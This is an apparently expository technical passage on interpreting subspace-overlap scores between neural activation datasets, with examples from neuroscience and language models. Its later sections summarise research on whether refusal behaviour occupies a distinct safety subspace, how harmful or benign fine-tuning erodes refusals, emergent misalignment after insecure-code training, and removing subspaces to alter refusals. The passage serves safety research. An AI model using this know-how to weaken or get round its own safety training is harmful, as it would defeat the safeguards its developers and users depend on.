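The expected overlap of two random subspaces follows from the same argument. Each of the k₁ directions in one subspace keeps k₂/d of its squared length in the other, so ‖VᵀW‖² averages k₁k₂/d. Dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives the baseline that Ponkshe and colleagues use for their Mode Subspace Overlap:

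expected overlap = max(k₁, k₂) / d

Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 XL have an expected overlap of 0.006. If one has 400 dimensions instead, the expected overlap rises to 0.25. Choosing the number of components to explain a fixed share of the variance can therefore raise the chance level a great deal without anyone noticing.

In the earlier example with four dimensions and two components, the overlap expected by chance is 2/4, or 0.5. Datasets A and B have exactly this overlap, and so do A and D. With a variance threshold of 95%, A needed all four directions. The expected overlap is then 4/4, so the score of 1 contained no information.

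The alignment index has a different chance level, because it divides the retained share by the largest share possible:

expected alignment index = (k / d) / largest possible share

| Projected dataset | Reference dataset | Retained share | Expected by chance | Alignment index | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| C | A | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.86 |
| D | A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
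| A | D | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

C's perfect index is only slightly above chance. C varies almost equally in all four directions, so any two would capture nearly as much of its variance as the best two. Only D's score on A's components is far above chance, and A's score on D's components is below chance.

### Why real activations beat this floor so easily

With a random orientation, all d directions are equally likely, but a transformer's activations vary more along some directions than others. Suppose that 90% of the variance in any text's activations lies in the same 100 of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, with equal variance in each. Ten directions picked at random from those 100 would retain 9% of the variance, about 14 times the floor of 0.6% expected from a random orientation. Two datasets would therefore seem strongly related even if they had nothing in common except the model.

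A dominant direction of the kind described earlier has an even larger effect. If it holds 90% of every dataset's variance, nearly every retained share will be about 0.9. Ponkshe and colleagues found that all the sets of prompts they compared overlapped by more than the random baseline, whether or not the prompts were harmful.

To correct for this, a researcher can draw random subspaces that favour the same directions as the model's activations. The researcher estimates a covariance matrix from a broad sample of activations, draws k random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and makes them perpendicular to one another. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of scores expected from directions that are typical of the model but otherwise unrelated to the reference dataset. The average score is about 0.08 in the example with 100 favoured dimensions. It is about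 0.89 in the example with the dominant direction, because nearly every draw of ten vectors includes that direction.

### Motor cortex as a model of the test

Elsayed and colleagues used this kind of baseline in the study that introduced the alignment index. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, in the parts of motor cortex that control reaching. A target appeared in one of eight places, and the monkey waited for a signal before reaching for it. They compared 300 milliseconds of activity during preparation with 300 milliseconds around the movement. At each moment, they subtracted each neuron's average over all the reaches, so a rise or fall shared by all the reaches could not affect the result.

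Most neurons were active in both periods. Even so, the top ten components from one period captured very little of the variance in the other, and the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys.

Two small sets of directions in a large space are usually close to perpendicular, so a low index could have arisen by chance. Elsayed and colleagues therefore estimated the covariance of the neurons over the whole task and drew 10,000 random subspaces from it. The real index was significantly lower than the random ones (p < 0.001), which means that activity in the two periods overlapped less than chance would predict given that covariance.

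They also computed the index for simulated activity from four existing models of motor cortex. All four gave higher values than the monkeys' activity did, so the test ruled out models that researchers had actually proposed.

Two sets of activity can score below chance and still be related. A linear function of preparatory activity predicted the later movement activity with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues later built a network model (*Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, 2023) in which the two subspaces are nearly perpendicular because individual neurons change their preferred direction and response strength between the two periods.

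The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons from 21 people who chased prey on a screen with a joystick. They estimated how each neuron responded to the player's position and to the prey's. The top ten components of the responses to the player's position captured 12.4% of the variance in the responses to the position of the prey that the player went on to catch. Ten uniformly random directions among 726 neurons would capture 1.4%, so by that standard the two sets of responses are strongly related.

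But Chericoni and colleagues drew 1,000 random subspaces from the combined covariance of the two sets of responses, and the real alignment index, 0.15, was significantly lower than the indices for those subspaces. By the stricter standard, the neurons keep the two positions more separate than expected by chance.

For a language model, the claim is usually that two datasets are unusually similar, so the test is reversed and the score has to exceed nearly all of the random ones. The researcher also has to choose which text to estimate the covariance from. If the researcher uses ordinary web text, two sets of arithmetic prompts might score above the baseline just because both contain numbers. Using a broad sample of arithmetic prompts instead means that the two sets have to share something more specific to score above it.

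Random vectors are only a substitute for real data, so it is more convincing, where possible, to project several unrelated real datasets, such as recipes, court rulings and computer code, onto the same reference components. If recipes score as high as the dataset of interest, the score is not evidence of a special relationship, however far it is above k/d.

### Do texts really use random subspaces?

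tailcalled's forum post on Llama-3-8B seems to show the opposite of crowding, since the overlaps between texts matched those of uniformly random subspaces to within about 1%. The method explains much of this result.

For each of four texts, tailcalled searched for the fewest directions that the text needs. To rank the directions, tailcalled stacked the vectors from every layer and every token in one matrix. A short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of 4,096 directions. The other three texts were a passage on relativity, a message congratulating a team, and a list of English words with French translations.

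As a check, tailcalled generated new text with the restricted model. The text was ungrammatical but repeatedly mentioned being happy, so the subspace did preserve something about the original.

Subspaces this large overlap heavily whatever the texts have in common, so agreement to within 1% is less meaningful than it sounds. The post's results imply that each text's subspace typically fills roughly 64% of the space. Two subspaces of that size must share at least 28% of the space and would share 41% by chance.

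A few strong shared directions would hardly change the total overlap between two subspaces. Two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces share about 868 dimensions' worth of squared length (1,886²/4,096). If they also had ten directions in common, the expected total would rise only to 871, a change well within a 1% error, but a reconstruction score with k = 10 might be very high.

The length of the texts is also a problem, because the matrix has one row for each combination of layer and token. With 32 layers and roughly 70 tokens, the text about the meaning of life gives about 2,250 rows, which can span at most that many dimensions. The 1,886 dimensions counted for this text are over 80% of that maximum, so a longer version might well have required more.

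Pooling the layers, which tailcalled named as a possible problem, combines directions that matter in only one layer into a single large subspace. If two texts used the same few directions at layer 10 but different ones at layer 25, the pooled overlap would not show either fact.

A larger experiment in the same post suggests that the subspaces are not random. tailcalled had the model generate 1,291 texts, found a subspace for each and analysed them all together. The analysis gives each direction a number that roughly counts the texts that use it. These counts ran from about 625 to nearly 1,291. Because about half of the texts used even the least used direction, tailcalled inferred that Llama-3-8B has no directions reserved for particular subjects.

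For N independent, random subspaces of any size in a space this large, the counts should stay within about √N of their average. Here √N is 36, so the counts should have covered a range of at most 72, but they covered about 670. Some directions therefore belong to nearly every text's subspace, as crowding would predict, although the generated texts were mostly mathematics exercises and may have been unusually alike.

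Comparing two texts at a time could easily miss that more texts use some directions than others. If the share of texts using a direction varied evenly from 48% to 100% across directions, the average overlap between two texts would exceed chance by only about 2% of the space. A better test would keep the layers separate, use a small fixed k, and compare the results with those for random subspaces drawn from the model's covariance.

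### How high could the score have been?

Sampling error also limits how high the score can be. The held-out comparison described earlier, which splits one dataset into random halves, gives an estimate of this limit.

Amematsro and colleagues build the ceiling into the index. They split the trials for each condition into halves, A₁ and A₂ for condition A and B₁ and B₂ for condition B. Their formula is equivalent to:

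corrected index = ½ × [ index(A, B) / index(A₁, A₂) + index(B, A) / index(B₁, B₂) ]

Here index(A, B) is the alignment index for A projected onto B's components. Each index in the formula is an average over the possible pairings of halves. If A and B have an index of 0.6 in both directions, and the halves of each have an index of 0.8, the corrected value is 0.75. Because the formula averages the two directions, its two terms are worth reporting separately.

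In the monkeys' motor cortex, the corrected index averaged 0.41 in one animal and 0.51 in the other. It was as low as 0.14 between steady pushes and fast rhythmic ones, but 0.81 in both animals between slow rhythmic pushes and slow ramps. The high values show that the method could detect shared directions in these recordings when they existed, which helps in interpreting the low values.

The motor units that drive the muscles had a much higher average index, 0.85. But there were far fewer motor units than cortical neurons, which raises the chance level. Amematsro and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each and the same k, and the cortical index was still far lower.

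The meaning of a score depends on the highest score that noise allows. Chericoni and colleagues also compared each neuron's map of the player's position with its map of the prey's, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.13, but maps of the same position from two halves of the data reached only 0.22. The maps of the two positions were therefore more than half as similar as noise allowed.

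### Shuffling the labels

A split-half ceiling gives the score to expect if two datasets come from the same source. Permuting the dataset labels turns this into a significance test. The researcher pools the texts from both datasets, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the components and scores the groups, then repeats this a thousand times. If the real score is lower than almost all of the shuffled scores, that is evidence that the datasets differ.

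This "chance level" is usually near the top of the scale, while the one from random subspaces is usually near the bottom. If a real score falls between the two, the datasets share more than random subspaces would but are still distinguishable. Studies that report only a p-value "against chance" need to state which chance level they tested against.

*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled data in this way. Four people with spinal cord injuries controlled a cursor using electrodes in their motor cortex. The researchers tested whether activity differed between periods when the cursor approached its target and periods when it moved away. They shuffled the pooled data by cutting it into 40 chunks and assigning 20 to each group. They used chunks because neighbouring moments are similar, so shuffling individual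 moments would have put near-copies in both groups. In three of the four people, the alignment index was significantly lower for the real data than for the shuffled data.

Unequal sample sizes may explain part of that gap. The shuffled groups were equally large, but the real data usually included more data from good control than from errors. The smaller set gives noisier components, which lowers the real index even if the underlying activity is the same. Shuffling the data into groups of the original sizes avoids this problem.

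When shuffling the dataset labels, a researcher should keep all versions of a story together, as when holding out texts, because they are near-copies. If both datasets contain the same stories, the researcher can instead swap the labels within each story, which keeps the subject matter balanced.

To test only whether two datasets vary in the same directions, the researcher should subtract each dataset's own mean before pooling the activations and shuffling them. If the researcher subtracts the means for the real score but pools the raw activations for the shuffled one, both shuffled groups will contain texts from each dataset, so both will vary along the line between the two means. This shared variation raises the shuffled score, so datasets that vary in identical directions could still score lower than the shuffled groups.

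Comparisons among many datasets need a different kind of shuffling, because pairs that share a dataset are not independent. Sixteen datasets give 120 pairs, and each dataset appears in fifteen of them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's the Geometry, Not the Model*, used brain scans from 16 sites to test whether the subspace overlap between two sites predicts how well an autism classifier trained at one site works at the other. In each of 5,000 permutations, they relabelled whole sites, which kept all the overlaps involving a site together. The same procedure could test whether prompts that share an answer also have higher reconstruction scores.

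### Tokens and untrained networks

Even a score that passes these tests may reflect only the words the datasets share, rather than anything the model learned to do with them. A simple control is to shuffle the words within each story while leaving the final instruction intact. If shuffled science fiction stories score as high as the originals on the components of fantasy stories, the plot and grammar contribute little to the score.

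A fall in the score on scrambled text is harder to interpret, because such text is unlike almost anything in the training data and the model may represent it differently for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this problem with matched text, which consists of ordinary passages with the same number of tokens, the same ending and as many of the same words as possible, but without the property of interest. In a study of questions about genre, the passages might contain the words "genre" and "story" but ask for something else.

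Running the same texts through an untrained network tests for the combined effect of shared tokens and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why this test is needed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe what each learned feature responded to, and measured how well the descriptions identified the right tokens in new examples.

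In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, both on this test and on how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, the descriptions were hardly better than guesses. The usual scores may therefore be high largely because each token has a consistent vector, which a random network passes on to later layers.

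Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the tokens that activated each feature. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

Reconstruction scores could have the same weakness, because two datasets with many words in common will have similar activations even in a network that has learned nothing. Repeating Jorgensen's rewording experiment on copies of the models with random weights would be a good check. If the ranking of the questions in GPT-2 small came from surface similarity, a similar ranking might appear in its random copy. The ranking by meaning in the last layer of GPT-2 XL should disappear in that model's random copy.

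Heap and colleagues made random copies by using the models' original starting weights, or by replacing the trained weights with random numbers that kept the mean and variance of each matrix. In one version, they also kept the trained token vectors. The copies with matched variance behaved more like the trained models than the copies with the original starting weights did, so they are the stricter control.

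The raw scores of trained and untrained networks are not directly comparable, because training can concentrate most of the variance in one direction, as the earlier figures for Pythia-160M showed. This alone can raise the score of any two datasets that share that direction. The comparison should use how several datasets rank within each network, or where each score falls between that network's own covariance-matched baseline and split-half ceiling.

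## What has subspace overlap shown about harmful prompts and fine-tuning?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even if the data contain nothing harmful. Some defences assume that safety depends on a few directions inside the model, which a developer could protect during fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues used subspace overlap to look for such directions in both activations and weights.

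### Harmful prompts and maths problems

The test on activations compared 5,000 competition maths problems, used as useful prompts, with two harmful sets of the same size. One came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and the other from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements. The test ran all three sets through Llama and Qwen models, before and after further fine-tuning, and recorded one activation per prompt at every layer.

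They then computed Mode Subspace Overlap, which compares the directions needed to account for a chosen fraction η of each set's squared length. They varied η and averaged the results over the layers between 65% and 90% of the way through each network.

Every pair of sets overlapped more than random subspaces would, but this is a weak test. If the models had a subspace for harmful content, the two harmful sets should also have overlapped more with each other than with the maths problems, but in some cases they did not. The amount of overlap depended more on the model than on the safety of the prompts. Further tests, mostly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, gave similar results for individual layers, earlier tokens, and harmless prompts from a refusal dataset in place of the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a distinct safety subspace, and that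 safety alignment is "not linearly separable".

However, the two harmful sets differ in form as well as content. BeaverTails prompts are questions, while ToxiGen prompts are statements, some of which are harmless. If form affects the activations more than harmfulness does, their subspaces could overlap little even if the model represents harmfulness along a single direction.

### Sets that overlap can still be separable

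If harmfulness moved every activation in a harmful set by the same amount in the same direction, centring each set on its own mean would hide this shift completely.

Ponkshe and colleagues apparently did not centre the activations, since they describe stacking them in a matrix and decomposing it without subtracting a mean. If so, the mean can dominate the result. If the mean is as large as in the models that Holmström and colleagues measured, one direction may be enough to reach an η of 0.85 in each set. The overlap would then be roughly the squared cosine between the two mean activations, and a difference due to harmfulness would have only a small effect on it.

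For example, suppose activations vary along only four axes of a much larger space. The maths problems have a mean of (10, 0, 0, 0) and variances of 0, 4, 2 and 0.04. The harmful prompts have the same variances but a mean of (10, 0, 0, 2).

| Centring | η | Directions kept per set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.99 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Each set on its own mean | 0.99 | 2 | 1 |

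The fourth coordinate is close to 0 for maths problems and close to 2 for harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A classifier that checks whether this coordinate is above 1 would almost never make a mistake, even though the sets look nearly the same on all three scores.

Harmful prompts are also easy to separate from benign ones in real models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained linear probes, which classify an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.96 to 0.97. Harmful and benign activations can therefore be linearly separable even when their subspaces overlap heavily.

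A successful probe does not establish that a model has a safety subspace either. In the same study, probes on base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94. Probes may also detect a prompt's source or wording. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), probes separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.79 at a middle layer and 0.87 at an early one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

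In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim than "not linearly separable". They accept that changing an activation along certain directions at one layer of one model can strongly affect refusals. But they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace, encoding only safety, that a developer could edit without making the model less useful. Overlap between sets of prompts can't settle this because it doesn't measure the effects of editing the directions.

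### Fine-tuning updates with equal overlap and different effects

The experiments on weights are a more direct test because they measure changes in behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. They fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, kept only the part of the weight change along some of these directions, and tested the resulting model.

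The retained share of the weight change grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. It was about the same for the leading alignment directions, alignment directions picked at random, and directions from a random matrix, and for both kinds of fine-tuning. By this measure, the alignment directions had no special connection to harmful fine-tuning.

The effects on behaviour varied more. These results are for Llama 2 7B with half of the directions kept. Harmfulness is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that another language model gave the answers.

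| Part of the weight change kept | Maths accuracy after maths fine-tuning | Harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Along the leading alignment directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Along randomly picked alignment directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Along directions from a random matrix | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

Two parts of a weight change can therefore be equally large and have different effects, so the retained share alone does not reliably predict behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the leading directions strengthen both useful and harmful learning, and so are not specific to safety. The table supports this only in part. The leading directions produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, while the random ones produced 21% to 25%. For accuracy, the shares were 60% and 50%. In this model, the leading directions seem to matter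 more for harmfulness than for accuracy, though the two scales are hard to compare and the differences in accuracy are small.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning data were 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. When the researchers removed the leading alignment directions from the weight change, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. This is better evidence against the proposed defences than the overlap between prompts, because a developer who used such a defence would face the same trade-off. It does not rule out a defence that removes other directions.

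They also found that the weight changes from maths and harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than the harmful change did with the alignment change. But both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make their weight changes similar regardless of the data.

### Can overlap predict what fine-tuning will change?

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it misbehave broadly. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is much stronger on some questions than on others. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code, its average harmlessness score fell from 97 to 80 out of 100 on a question about making money quickly, but only from 100 to 99 on a question about a dinner party.

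These findings suggest that fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the training prompts, and that the change spreads to other prompts whose activations already lie along similar directions. If so, a researcher could predict before fine-tuning which other prompts it will affect.

They tested this on three combinations of model, training data and evaluation questions, all using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. One combination had 1,414 general questions, and the other two used the same 320 questions about harmful subjects. The procedure was:

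1. Before fine-tuning, calculate each evaluation prompt's retained norm ratio on the training prompts' components, centring on the training mean as described earlier.
2. Fine-tune the model, run all the prompts again, and record how far and in what direction each activation has shifted.
3. Compute the principal components of the training prompts' shifts, and use them, together with the mean training shift, to reconstruct each evaluation prompt's shift.
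4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each reconstructed shift and the true one.
5. Test whether evaluation prompts with a higher retained norm ratio in step 1 have a higher cosine in step 4.

For step 3, with last-token activations, the average cosine rose steadily as the number of components increased from 1 to 128, reaching about 0.7 to 0.9. Training and evaluation prompts therefore shifted in related directions. Part of this similarity comes from the mean training shift, which every reconstruction includes.

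For step 5, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that rises and then levels off. Its R² is the fraction of the variation in the cosine that the curve accounts for. They repeated the fit with random directions in place of the training prompts' components in step 1. The results below are averages over the three combinations. The models have 64 layers, so layer 32 is halfway through.

| Activation | Layer | k | R², training components | R², random directions |
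|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 32 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Last token | 32 | 128 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Last token | 64 | 16 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Last token | 64 | 128 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Average over the prompt | 32 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average over the prompt | 32 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average over the prompt | 64 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Average over the prompt | 64 | 128 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

For the last token at layer 32, the retained norm ratio strongly predicts how similarly a prompt's activation will shift. It is a much weaker predictor at the last layer, and weaker still for averaged activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that averaging can dilute the relevant information, while the last token's activation is most relevant to the model's next word.

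The random control is easy to beat because a random subspace retains about the same share of every activation. Its retained norm ratio therefore hardly varies between prompts and can't predict much. A stricter control would use components from a different fine-tuning dataset. If the components of insecure-code prompts predicted the shifts after financial fine-tuning equally well, the prediction would not depend on overlap with the actual training prompts.

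### From prediction to explanation

Because the fit at layer 32 is strong, someone about to fine-tune a similar model could use the retained norm ratio to guess which prompts' activations will shift in the same directions as those of the training prompts. The fit does not show that the overlap causes the similar shifts, because something else about the prompts could cause both.

Format is one candidate, because prompts that look alike may have similar activations before fine-tuning and also trigger the new behaviour afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote training examples from an advice-seeking format into a coding format, and vice versa, without altering their content, and misalignment rates dropped significantly. This fits the explanation that format matters, but changing the format could also work by changing the overlap. An experiment could separate these explanations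 by rewriting the training prompts in several ways, measuring the overlap for each version before fine-tuning, and checking whether the shifts follow the overlap when the format stays the same.

Subject matter is another possible explanation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved activations about 3 to 5 times as far on prompts from the training domain as on neutral ones. The cosine in Zhang and colleagues' test ignores the size of the shift, so a prompt could have a high cosine even if its activation barely moved and the model's answer hardly changed.

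The test also predicts shifts in activations, not harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the retained norm ratio predicts harmlessness scores. In a separate analysis, they predicted these scores from the evaluation prompts' activations before fine-tuning, using their squared length along each of 150 random directions. The R² on held-out prompts was between 0.22 and 0.52. This prediction did not use the training prompts' activations, so it may partly reflect which questions tend to draw harmful answers regardless of the fine-tuning data.

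Other research disagrees about how well similarity predicts the loss of safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) grouped ordinary instruction data by the similarity of a model's representations. In one dataset, fine-tuning on a group of very similar examples did more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples that an earlier method had picked as most harmful. In another dataset, each group corresponded to a different question format, so format may matter too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the damage depends on the task and not on similarity. It cites work that used training gradients to find the harmful subsets of benign data, which simple similarity would not have been enough to find.

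These positions do not directly conflict, because they concern different kinds of similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared training prompts with evaluation prompts, while *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compared training examples with one another. Near-identical training examples could damage safety whether or not they overlap with the evaluation prompts.

### Do overlaps between refusal categories depend on the settings?

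Sharma and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts if removing one category's subspace from a model's activations will also change the model's refusals in other categories. Their five categories were harmful, copyrighted, sexual, deceptive and otherwise forbidden requests.

To find each category's subspace, they ran every request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each request, they took the difference between the last-token activations from the two runs. They then centred these differences and computed their principal components. Centring removes the average effect of switching instructions, so the components describe how this effect varies between requests.

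Before measuring overlap, they also removed the directions most closely related to the model's choice between refusing and complying, since these could make all the categories look alike. How many to remove is a matter of judgement. This table gives the average overlap between categories for each number removed, followed in brackets by its correlation with the size of the effect on other categories. They do not report the correlation for removing nothing.

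| Directions removed | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.59 (0.54) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.30 (0.23) |
| 2 | 0.67 (0.43) | 0.27 (0.16) | 0.33 (0.21) |
| 3 | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.26 (0.11) | 0.33 (0.06) |
| 4 | 0.63 (0.02) | 0.23 (0.10) | 0.30 (−0.04) |

Removing two directions, as in the main analysis, lowered the average overlap only in Llama. In Gemma and Mistral it rose slightly, so shared refusal directions were not inflating the average there. Once the researchers had removed at least one direction, the average overlap was fairly stable, but the correlation, and therefore the overlap's predictive value, was not. In Llama the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.02 as they removed more directions, while the overlap hardly changed.

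The sample also affects the subspaces. Sharma and colleagues tested resampling at the eighth layer from the end, where different categories overlapped by 0.54 in Llama and 0.31 in both Gemma and Mistral. A category overlapped with its own resampled version somewhat more than with other categories in Llama and Gemma, but barely more in Mistral.

The number of components had a large effect on the interventions, which became less selective as the subspace grew. At that layer in Gemma, removing one direction changed the model's preference for refusing by an average of 2.1 log-probability units in the same category and 1.2 in the others. Removing two changed it by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1.

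With the main settings, the rank correlation between overlap and effect was 0.46 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.31 in Mistral. Each correlation uses 240 data points, which are far from independent because they come from 20 ordered pairs of categories measured at 12 neighbouring layers. The interventions removed the original subspaces, but the overlaps were calculated from subspaces without the refusal directions. Results were no more consistent in larger models. The ordinary correlation was about 0.35 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.21 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral showed a different trend.

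Part of the difficulty is that overlap is the same in both directions, while the effect of removing a subspace can depend heavily on which one is removed. In Gemma, the subspaces for harmful requests and otherwise forbidden requests had an overlap of 0.22. Removing the subspace for otherwise forbidden requests lowered the preference for refusing harmful requests by 6.71 units, but removing the subspace for harmful requests lowered the preference for refusing otherwise forbidden ones by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues found that the effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace was also closely aligned with the refusal directions, though this relationship was weaker in Mistral.

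## Does a high score mean the model performs the same computation?

A high reconstruction score means that the projected activations lie mostly within the reference subspace. A researcher who concludes from this that the model performs the same computation on both datasets has to assume three more things, any of which can be false: that a position in this subspace has the same meaning for both datasets, that the subspace contains what later layers use, and that the shared directions come from the model's processing and not just from the texts. Concluding from a low score that the computations differ requires the assumption that a model always uses the same directions for the same operation, which can also be false.

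### When shared directions mean shared factors

The inference works best if a model uses a factored representation, where each independent aspect of the input has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Datasets in which the same aspects vary would then share directions.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small GPT-2-style transformers do this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated training data from five hidden random processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations became a single token, and nothing about the token revealed which symbols it stood for.

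To predict the next token well, the model has to track what the sequence so far implies about all five processes. Each process takes two numbers, so tracking them separately needs 10 dimensions. Tracking every joint combination of their states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

After training, 11 dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance in the residual stream. Separate tracking predicts 10 and joint tracking predicts 135. Larger models, with enough room for joint tracking, gave similar results.

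Shai and colleagues found the subspace for each process by varying its symbols while holding those of the other four fixed, subtracting the mean for each fixed configuration, and computing principal components. During training, the overlap between the subspaces of different processes fell sharply, but only for the first two components of each.

In such a model, a reconstruction score has a clear meaning. Suppose processes 1 and 2 vary in the reference dataset, processes 2 and 3 vary in the projected dataset, and each process contributes the same variance. If the processes' subspaces are exactly perpendicular, four reference components will retain half of the projected dataset's variance, the half due to process 2.

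Aspects of real text, such as topic and tone, are rarely independent, so Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones. With this noise, tracking each factor separately lost useful information. The models still settled into about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, though they later expanded into more when there was a lot of noise. This suggests that transformers tend to learn factored representations even when these are not ideal, but the evidence comes from short artificial sequences. Even when the representation is factored, the score shows only which factors vary in both datasets, not what the model does with them.

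### One subspace, different meanings

Suppose one set of prompts asks whether a number is even and another asks whether it is odd. Near the last layer, the model's activation is (5, 0) when the answer is "Yes" and (−5, 0) when it is "No". If each set contains equally many even and odd numbers, their clouds of points are identical, so the score is perfect for any k and any method of centring. But the number 4 is at (5, 0) when the prompt asks whether it is even and at (−5, 0) when the prompt asks whether it is odd.

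The model has computed opposite properties of the number, and the score reflects only the shared format of the answers. A set of yes-or-no questions about chemistry and another about football could score just as high.

Datasets can also fill the same subspace in different ways. Take these two:

- Dataset G: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1)
- Dataset H: (3, −3), (−3, 3), (1, 1) and (−1, −1)

With k = 2, each dataset's components reconstruct the other dataset perfectly. But if a neuron in the next layer adds the two coordinates, its input is 6, −6, 0 and 0 for G and 0, 0, 2 and −2 for H. The kind of text that affects this neuron most in G doesn't affect it at all in H. Keeping only one component would reveal the difference, because G's first component retains only 10% of H's variance. A larger k can therefore hide differences in how two datasets use a subspace.

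### Different subspaces, one operation

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose a model stores two quantities, a and b, as (a, b, 0, 0) for one dataset and as (0, 0, a, b) for another. Neither dataset's components retain any of the other's activations. But a neuron that adds all four coordinates computes a + b for both. A linear map that swaps the first two coordinates with the last two turns one representation into the other.

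The model that Shai and colleagues trained has a similar structure. Three of the five processes it tracks are of the same type, but it tracks them in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If two datasets each varied a different one of these three processes and nothing else, they would reconstruct each other badly, even though the model makes the same kind of inference about both. The linked but nearly perpendicular subspaces in monkeys' motor cortex are another example.

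The implications of a low score therefore depend on what "the same computation" means. A score of zero doesn't rule out that the model computes the same function of the same quantities. It is stronger evidence against the model using the same neurons and attention heads, but still not conclusive, since one neuron can read from both subspaces, as in the example with a and b.

### Important signals with little variance

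Principal components capture the directions with the highest variance, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with networks that had to compute several features of an input, all equally important to the task.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

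When the researchers kept only two principal components of that layer, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. A reference subspace that included the easy direction but missed the hard one would lower the retained share by only about 0.05, even though the network would lose the ability to do half of its task.

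The researchers also confirmed that the network used both directions. Shifting activations far enough along one direction reversed the network's output for that direction's feature on every input, without changing its output for the other feature. Reversing the output for the hard feature took a smaller shift.

Training on the hard feature first reduced the bias but did not remove it, so the order of learning explains only part of it. Common features also took up more variance than rare ones, and in transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to take up more. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, so the bias does not always favour easy features.

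Similarity scores also have this bias. Lampinen and colleagues compared separate networks by the distances between their representations of the same inputs. Two networks that each computed a pair of hard features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. This method differs from reconstruction, but both give more weight to features with more variance.

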